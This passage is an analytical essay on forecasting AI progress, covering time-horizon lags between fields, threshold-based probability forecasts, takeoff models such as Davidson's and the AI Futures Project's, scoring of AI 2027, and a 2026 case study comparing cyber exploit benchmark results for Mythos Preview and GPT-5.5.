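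The estimated lag depends more on the doubling time than on the size of the gap. If records of the leading field go back far enough, it is safer to look up when that field was at the lagging field's level. On METR's revised scale, GPT-4 had a software horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 121 minutes in April 2025. That is a 35-fold rise in 25 months, so a field 35 times behind o3 was where software had been two years earlier. This agrees with METR's estimate and with the four-month column.

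Either way, the estimated lag describes the past. A forecaster who expects computer use to reach today's software level in two years has to assume that both fields will keep doubling steadily and at the same speed. A small difference in speed closes a gap slowly. If computer use doubled every three months and software every four, computer use would gain one doubling a year, and a 40-fold gap would take more than five years to close. If self-driving doubled every 20 months, it would fall behind a field that doubles every four months by a factor of about five each year. Its lag would keep growing, so any single estimate of the lag would soon be wrong.

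A jump can also be measured against the trend in the steady case. Suppose computer use had a horizon of two minutes in March 2025, when software's was 100 minutes, and both then doubled every four months. Computer use should reach 64 minutes by November 2026, still about 23 months behind. If tests instead found a horizon of eight and a half hours, computer use would be three doublings, or 12 months, above the trend, and the lag would fall to about 11 months. If computer use then went back to doubling every four months, the lag would stay at 11 months, because the jump was a level shift. With a slope change, the lag would keep shrinking with each new model.

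METR's comparison included few fields with short horizons, and METR didn't know whether such fields would catch up or stagnate. To judge which is more likely, a forecaster has to ask why the field is behind.

### What makes a field lag or lead

The best-known advantage a field can have is work that can be checked automatically, which gives reinforcement learning the grader it needs. METR's November results fit this, since models did well on tasks a computer can score and poorly on research judgment. OpenAI's breakdown fits less well, because agents did better at communication than at building infrastructure, even though programs are easier to test than status reports. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or a passable message may count as a success more often than passable code does. To isolate the effect of checking, a forecaster should compare tasks that take people equally long.

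A field can also lag because the necessary data doesn't exist in a form a model can use. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives the example of email. Models write fluent emails much faster than people do, but a good reply may depend on a conversation in a corridor or on the sender's preferences, which nobody has written down. A more capable model still won't have those facts. If an office started recording its meetings and gave the model access, the model's emails could improve suddenly without any change in the model.

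The cost of an attempt affects both training and use. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so models can easily improve on them through reinforcement learning. For expensive work, it has proposed measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. In other tests, METR has also seen agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. This suggests that fields with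 costly experiments will lag even when a computer can score the result.

Developers' investment can change faster than the other conditions. The Claude models' lead in software, for instance, is consistent with Anthropic's long focus on it. By contrast, METR notes that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmarks may also be concentrated in fields where researchers already expect progress, which would make AI progress look faster overall than it is. A forecaster for a neglected field should look for signs that developers are buying its data or hiring its experts, since that work may not affect scores until months later.

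Physical equipment slows a field because gathering experience takes machines, space and time. Self-driving was the slowest field in METR's comparison, improving roughly a fifth as fast as a field that doubles every four months. But METR measured it by the average time between failures, so the comparison with software is loose. Researchers in some physical fields may get around the shortage of experience, as Physical Intelligence did when it trained robots on a few hours of video of people.

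Dependence on vision also holds a field back. OSWorld found that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor vision can't explain the whole lag in computer use, though, because models were also far behind on WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying text instead of looking at it. Much of AI's recent acceleration came from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. If this helps less with vision than with text, a field that depends on vision has probably benefited less.

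These advantages tend to occur together. Software has nearly all of them and driving has almost none, so comparing the two can't show which advantage matters most. Forecasters can learn more from mixed cases, such as a visual task that a computer can easily check, or a text-only task that nobody has paid to improve.

### Specialised systems and general models

A specialised system may be years ahead of general models in its field, and forecasters want to know whether its success suggests that general models will later succeed there too.

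*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming, then designed a strategy by hand. The system wrote many programs for each part of a problem, grouped the ones that behaved alike, and chose which to submit. With a limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

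About five months after the contest, OpenAI reported that o3, a more general model, had scored 395 on the same problems with the normal limit and without the hand-designed strategy. In its reasoning, o3 sometimes wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of a faster one, a tactic nobody had built in. The specialised system's extra steps had brought out an ability already within reach of general models, much as repeated attempts can reveal an ability before it shows in ordinary scores.

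Chess is the opposite case. Ho reports a calculation by the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that converts chess programs' ratings into time horizons, and it would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days. Ho acknowledges that the conversion is speculative, but the ratings were clearly no guide to when AI would be able to write a letter. Chess programs relied on searching through positions, a method with no use in most other work.

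Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge language models in their papers almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But biologists use language models largely for reading the literature, writing and coding, which are different jobs from AlphaFold's, so the count doesn't show that general models can replace it. To judge that, a forecaster needs results from both kinds of system on the same task.

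A specialised system gives useful advance notice of what general models will be able to do when its developers built it from a general model, or when its advantage comes from something a general model could learn, such as checking its own work. It gives little notice when it depends on a purpose-built design or on data that general models don't have. Even then, a general model can sometimes gain the ability by running the specialised program as a tool. A general agent with access to AlphaFold could suddenly become good at predicting protein shapes, but this wouldn't be a sign of progress in other fields.

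Past delays between specialised and general systems can help date a forecast. Suppose specialised software for reading old handwriting reached 80% accuracy in 2019, 90% in 2021 and 95% in 2024, while general models reached 80% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. The delay shrank from four years to three. If it shrinks by another year, general models should reach 95% in 2026. Two delays make a very short trend, but they are better evidence than the specialised software's latest score alone.

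### Whether human time measures difficulty

Calculating any of these lags means assuming that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI by a predictable amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems could do it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

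Across the whole set of tasks, the time humans took predicted difficulty for AI well. But difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, the curve was almost identical to METR's.

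The flat region is a particular problem for lagging fields such as computer use, where METR estimated a horizon of only a minute or two. If computer-use tasks behave like METR's software tasks, a small improvement could raise the horizon from three minutes to 30. With a doubling time of four months, that would look like up to 13 months of progress at once. Before calling this a breakthrough, a forecaster should check whether success rates also rose on tasks much longer than half an hour.

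The method may fit other fields even less well. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR found that price was no better a predictor on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

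The horizon also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups on repairs to METR's own software, and outside contractors took five to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor three hours might therefore take a maintainer between ten and 36 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals nine to 17 months of progress. If one field's times come from insiders and another's from outsiders, some of the apparent lag between the fields is due to how familiar the people were with the work.

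Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR tested too few people, chose them in a biased way and gave them unrealistic tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already listed several ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer scores every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR replies that people should read a two-hour task as what a new hire could do in two hours, and that it expects horizons across the economy to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also has some evidence that the trend holds in messier conditions. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but improved about as fast on those as on the tidier ones.

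### Horizons inside companies

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026 on Ramez Naam's website, compares benchmark horizons with Google's and OpenAI's own records. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for real research tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR horizons estimated from capability scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. By the lag formula, a 33-fold gap is a lag of about 20 months if horizons double every four months.

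Some of that gap comes from comparing different people. Benchmark times come from skilled outsiders, while company staff already know their own code. METR thought this difference might account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers may also give their tools harder tasks as the tools improve, and OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks. It also found that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so it matters whether a published success rate includes human help.

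In a 2025 comment on Ho's post, Thomas Kwa of METR said he expected tasks closer to real economic work to be harder by a constant factor, but AI performance on them to improve at similar rates. If so, forecasters could shift a benchmark forecast later by a fixed number of months.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. The next table comes from drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two rates for each month, counting two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7:

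| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is close to the benchmark trend and supports Kwa. The 80% horizon would take about 19 months to double at this pace. The 19-month figure is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those the curve is based on. But *The Real World vs the Graphs* also found slow growth at 80% between June and October, using OpenAI's more detailed records.

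Reliability may therefore be improving more slowly than the ability to succeed sometimes. Ho had raised this concern about benchmarks, noting that much real work needs a success rate of 95% or more. By his calculation, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute. METR answers that it can't measure 99% horizons without many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike on its tasks. In OpenAI's records, however, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon roughly doubled in seven months, from four to eight. For a field that can't tolerate frequent failures, a lag calculated from 50% horizons will probably be too short, so a forecaster should use 80% horizons or higher.

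## Building a threshold into a forecast

A forecaster can use a field's lag to predict a date only if the field keeps to its trend. If the field might leap once models reach some level of general capability, the forecaster doesn't know what that level is, or whether it exists, so the forecast has to be a probability.

### A worked example

Suppose law firms use AI to review contracts but have a lawyer check every result. They would stop checking routine contracts if the AI became reliable enough. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that this happens within a year. The numbers in this example are invented, although the starting level and speed of improvement resemble those of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

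General capability stands at 174 and rises by 14 points a year, so it should reach 188 a year from now. The forecaster's best guess for the field's threshold is also 188, and a bell curve with a mean of 188 and a standard deviation of 10 expresses the doubt about it. About two-thirds of such a curve lies between 178 and 198. The share below any level comes from a standard function, written Φ:

chance that the threshold is below 174 = Φ((174 − 188) ÷ 10) = Φ(−1.4) ≈ 8%

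chance that the threshold is below 188 = Φ(0) = 50%

The difference is 42%, but that is slightly too low. The firms still check everything, so the threshold can't be below today's level. The forecaster has to drop that 8% and divide by what remains:

(50% − 8%) ÷ (100% − 8%) ≈ 46%

This figure assumes that general capability governs contract review, as it would in Epoch AI's "deep" world. In a "contingent" world, the leap would wait until somebody did the legal work separately. The forecaster gives 60% to general capability and 40% to separate work, and thinks separate work would produce a leap in about one year out of ten:

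0.6 × 46% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 31%

Now suppose a year passes and the lawyers are still checking. If general capability governs the field, the chance of such a quiet year was 54.4%. If separate work does, it was 90%. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance that its explanation gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to one:

new weight on general capability = (0.6 × 0.544) ÷ (0.6 × 0.544 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 48%

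The forecaster is now less confident that a threshold in general capability exists, but the forecast for the following year goes up:

| Year | Weight on general capability at the start | Chance of a leap if it governs the field | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 46% | 31% |
| 2, after one quiet year | 48% | 84% | 45% |
| 3, after two quiet years | 14% | 97% | 22% |

In year 2, models pass through the levels where the threshold most likely lies. If there is no leap that year either, hardly any plausible levels are left, and the forecaster should mostly abandon the explanation. Writing down the forecasting model in advance fixes how much each year without a leap counts against the explanation. Otherwise, the forecaster can easily keep saying each year that the leap is about a year away.

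In the same model, the distinction between the deep and contingent worlds matters a great deal for forecasts about several fields. Suppose tax advice has the same numbers as contract review, the same explanation holds for both, and they share a threshold if general capability governs them. The chance that both leap within the year is then 0.6 × 46% + 0.4 × 10% × 10%, or about 28%. Treating the two fields as unrelated would give 31% × 31%, or about 10%.

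### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where the 31% comes from:

| Input | Lower value | Forecast | Higher value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the threshold, 188 | 178 | 49% | 198 | 13% |
| Points gained per year, 14 | 11 | 24% | 28 | 59% |
| Standard deviation, 10 | 5 | 34% | 20 | 24% |
| Weight on general capability, 60% | 40% | 24% | 80% | 38% |
| Yearly chance from separate work, 10% | 5% | 29% | 20% | 35% |

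The position of the threshold and the speed of progress matter most, so they need the best evidence.

If the threshold comes from what users will accept, the index's own formula can help place it. Suppose the firms would stop checking once AI got 95% right on a contract benchmark with a difficulty of 159 and a slope of 0.1. Today's model should score about 82%. Solving the formula for the capability that gives a score s puts the threshold at

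C = D + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α = 159 + ln(19) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 188

If the firms would insist on 98%, the threshold moves to 198 and the forecast falls to 13%. Talking to a few lawyers could therefore improve this forecast more than further statistical analysis. If the threshold instead lies in the model's abilities, lightly fine-tuning weaker models gives a better estimate of where it is.

The standard deviation should come from past errors. If the forecaster has estimated thresholds for other fields in the same way and typically missed by ten points, ten is a fair figure. The forecaster should also check the 8% before dropping it. Models may have already crossed the threshold unnoticed because the firms use an old model or prompt it badly. Testing a current model with better prompts would settle that.

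The assumed speed of 14 points a year is harder to defend than it was a year ago. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's investigation of Anthropic, the company's internal capability index rose by an estimated 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the new rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. This is one company's index, on its own scale, so a forecaster shouldn't simply replace 14 with 29. But someone who saw a 25% chance that the public index would double its pace could weight the two cases accordingly, which gives 0.75 × 31% + 0.25 × 59% ≈ 38%.

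Forecasters should give general capability more weight if there is evidence of transfer, such as models improving at legal tasks no developer has trained them for. To estimate the chance of a leap from separate work, they can count past leaps in comparable fields. If 20 such fields had ten leaps among them in five years, the rate is ten in 100 field-years, or 10% a year for each field.

### Davidson's gap in effective compute

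The best-known published models forecast the automation of AI research and eventually of all intellectual work, which is much bigger than contract review. They also have to represent how abruptly this automation would happen.

The researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), as summarised in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. Davidson then estimated the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of the tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so an algorithm that needs a third of the computing power for the same result triples effective compute. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and the remaining tasks are automated sooner. The, change is more abrupt when the gap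 is small.

Forecasters can use the growth rate of effective compute to estimate how many years the gap will take to cross. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms to get about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a hypothetical 10,000-fold gap would take four years to cross, and a tenfold gap would take one, not counting any help from AI. They also cite an estimate of 6 instead of 3 for algorithms, which would shorten the four years to about three.

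This design assumes a great deal of transfer between tasks. Effective compute alone determines which tasks AI can do, and tasks differ only in how much of it they need. In the model, nobody has to collect training data or build a grader for a neglected task. In a contingent world, where such work is necessary, AI could remain unable to do the last tasks long after effective compute had passed the level the model assigns to them.

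With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that updated figures give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later Epoch AI model with the same basic design, gives 2034 with its median settings.

The main criticism of both models is that they base the total requirement on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence, but it also gives the best reply to the criticism, which is that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. But the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also based his forecasts on the brain, predicted it for 2010 and later moved the date to 2040.

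For judging how abrupt progress will be, the estimated size of the gap is a bigger weakness than the estimated speed of crossing it. Newer data have corrected the speed estimate but haven't shown the gap's size, because that would require counting the research tasks already automated at several levels of effective compute.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's models represent abruptness as the time between milestones:

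| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research, and chooses experiments as well as the best human |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two |

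Between the first two milestones, the important skill is choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, which the group calls research taste. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but a company still has limited computing power to run them, so better taste eventually matters more than better code.

Once AI does all the research, the speed depends on a ratio, b, between the length of one doubling of AI's contribution to research and the length of the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take

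6 × (1 + b + b² + … + b⁹) months

That is about 19 months at b = 0.7 and about 13 years at b = 1.2. The threshold is b = 1, and the group's uncertainty spans it. *AI 2027* used roughly 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median is 1.2 if research taste is the only thing improving, but b is below 1 in 38% of simulations. Growing computing power makes the full model's takeoffs faster than these figures suggest.

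The model assumes less about transfer than Davidson's in one way, because it treats coding and research taste as separate skills. But it also converts AI's research ability into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project describes as very rough. Someone forecasting progress in medicine or law can use the model to estimate the speed of AI research, but needs separate evidence about how far their field will lag.

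#### Where to put the coding threshold

The December model estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a level that seemed long enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the result depends too heavily on one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that setting could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049. The paper argues that time horizons are too loosely defined for anyone to choose the setting precisely.

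The AI Futures Project largely accepted this in August 2026 and added two other ways to place the threshold, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

months to the threshold = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

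Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the forecast in spring 2028. Raising the requirement to 32 adds less than four months, because when a quantity grows exponentially, even a much higher threshold takes only a little longer to reach. By contrast, moving the threshold in the contract example changed the forecast more than almost anything else.

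Today's uplift matters more, since starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the threshold by almost a year. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was biased downwards because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs, and one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his.

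#### The November 2026 revision

METR's later findings at Anthropic did not fit the model's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

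One of their methods uses the calculation from the contract example on a larger scale. They kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date at which these reached the milestone was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the remaining futures were accelerating less steeply. A simpler method, extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, gave July or September 2027.

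Filtering is less reliable after an event that was very unlikely under the model. The model itself may be wrong, and the few simulations that match the event may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The evidence is also disputed, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much. *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's answer rules out training compute as the explanation, but not every other expense. Among people who accept the report, Cotra calculates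 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The group's own forecasts have shifted enough to justify wide ranges. Its December 2025 model put the median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder, about five years later than a comparable version of the *AI 2027* model did. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would help less before coding was fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's November estimate suggests that AI was helping much more than the December model had assumed.

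Lifland had also set his own December forecast about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify. Such mistakes could make a forecast too early or too late, so widening the range would have been a safer way to allow for them than moving the median.

### How trend forecasts did in 2025

Most of these models start by extending a trend, so it helps to know how well people extend trends. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict results for the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. About three-quarters of respondents had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

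The last column below converts scores into capability with the index's formula. Dividing one rise by another cancels a benchmark's slope, so comparing the forecast with the result doesn't require knowing the slope.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast progress as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
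| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 207% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only seven points too high. But gains near the top of the scale are hard to make, so the forecasters had in effect expected about twice the progress that occurred. Some had argued that developers were training hard for this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were sound and that the miss may have been chance. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where human experts score 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

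Respondents' largest financial error was in forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was nearer $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple each year. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

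They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons; OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Several of these misses concern what people would do. On Cybench, many respondents thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking looks dangerous. The revenue forecast depended on what customers would pay, and the opinion forecast on what the public would worry about. Cybench forecasters also tended to reason from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Similarly, forecasters who doubted the weapons risk argued that inventing new threats would be hard for a model. They also underestimated how well models could give useful help to people with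 only basic training, which is the other way to earn the higher rating.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. For the contract forecast, this suggests that when lawyers would stop checking is less certain than next year's capability score.

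Respondents' good result on FrontierMath is weaker evidence than it seems that leaps can be forecast. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who knew this were predicting the year after a leap. General expectations about AI made little difference, as people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

Forecasters since then have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Todd's own simple extrapolations of the trend were also too low, as happens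 when a trend gets steeper.

### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so people can compare the actual pace of events with the pace it predicted. If something predicted for 10 months after publication takes 12.5 months, events are moving at 10 ÷ 12.5, or 80%, of the predicted pace.

An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. A one-month delay over about five months means progress ran at a little over 80% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project published its own grading of the 2025 predictions in February 2026 and put the overall pace at about 65%. That figure is an average across categories, while averaging the fifteen individual predictions gives about 75%, but seven of those were about computing power.

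The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI's contribution to research had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project replied that the 17% was arguably too harsh. The group had written the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, so its starting estimate of uplift was too high. The group thought that by late 2025 uplift had reached roughly the level it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Revenue was at 80% of its predicted level when the scenario was graded, and later overtook the prediction.

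By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the pace it had forecast. It calculated that at 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Both the project and the survey respondents had overestimated public concern about AI, and this was the project's biggest error.

*The Real World vs the Graphs* applies a stricter test, the length of real research tasks AI can complete, and finds that the scenario overestimated it by a factor of more than 100. It acknowledges that the scenario used METR's scale to measure tasks and included a warning that real work might differ. Progress can therefore be close to the forecast on benchmarks but far behind it in practice.

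Forecasting with a pace score also requires assuming that events will keep moving at the same speed relative to the scenario. In February, AI's contribution to research was the scenario's weak point, but in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had stretched the remaining dates by the February score would have missed the change.

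## Checking the method on software exploits and mathematics in 2026

Two fields seemed to leap in 2026, so forecasters can test these methods on real events. In April, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking software for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their systems first. In about sixteen months, AI went from failing nearly all of the hardest mathematics benchmark problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

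### Writing exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is a working method for misusing it. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are different skills. Anthropic reported a leap in both, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clear public evidence of a leap only in writing exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a Cyber ECI, using a variant of its method for scoring mathematics and software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in scores since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. For comparison, Fable 5.2's five-month lead on the general index was already unusual. The evidence that Mythos was ahead of the trend is good, but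 the size of its lead is uncertain.

Epoch AI first had to adjust some of the benchmarks. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws, but its designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of exploit the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. Otherwise, a model close to the real limit would have appeared to have about a third of the test left to solve. Epoch AI found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

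### How an early version and easy tests hid the jump

A few weeks after the launch, the leap looked exaggerated. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos. The evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models. AISI runs two simulated attacks on whole networks. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

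The institute had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger one, which AISI tested later. This table combines figures from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | Expert-level tasks | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
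|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April version | No figure | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The people who saw no difference between the two companies' models were right about the version they had results for, but the comparison was rough. AISI's first report had put the early version at 73% on expert-level tasks, and AISI later revised that estimate by more than the gap between the two models.

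Ten runs are also too few to settle much. If two equally good models make ten runs each and complete nine in total, a particular one of them has an 18% chance of completing six or more. The newer benchmarks are better evidence. Both models had scored close to the maximum on older ones, such as Cybench, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym were harder and separated them. In September, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so a forecaster who relies on that benchmark will miss the next jump.

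AISI's time horizons had the same problem. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, at an 80% success rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat both trends, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because its longest task takes a person 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. The test is still useful for judging a jump because every model gets the same 2.5 million tokens per task, so a larger token budget can't explain why the newer models did better.

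The scoring of complete runs made the gain look more sudden than it was. Before Mythos, no model had finished The Last Ones. But the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also gives the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the early version and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Suppose that every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure. If p is the chance of getting through one step,

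average steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

An average of 16 implies p = 95.3%, and an average of 22 implies 97.6%. The chance of failing at each step roughly halved, which is a solid improvement but not a sudden new ability. However, the steps aren't equally hard. The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about two runs in ten, but the model finished none, probably because a few steps stopped it far more often than the rest.

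### Whose models to compare with

On AISI's expert-level tasks, the early version of Mythos scored 20 points more than Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but 3 points less than GPT-5.5. Mythos looks like a leap when compared only with Anthropic's other models, but the two companies reached about the same level in the same month.

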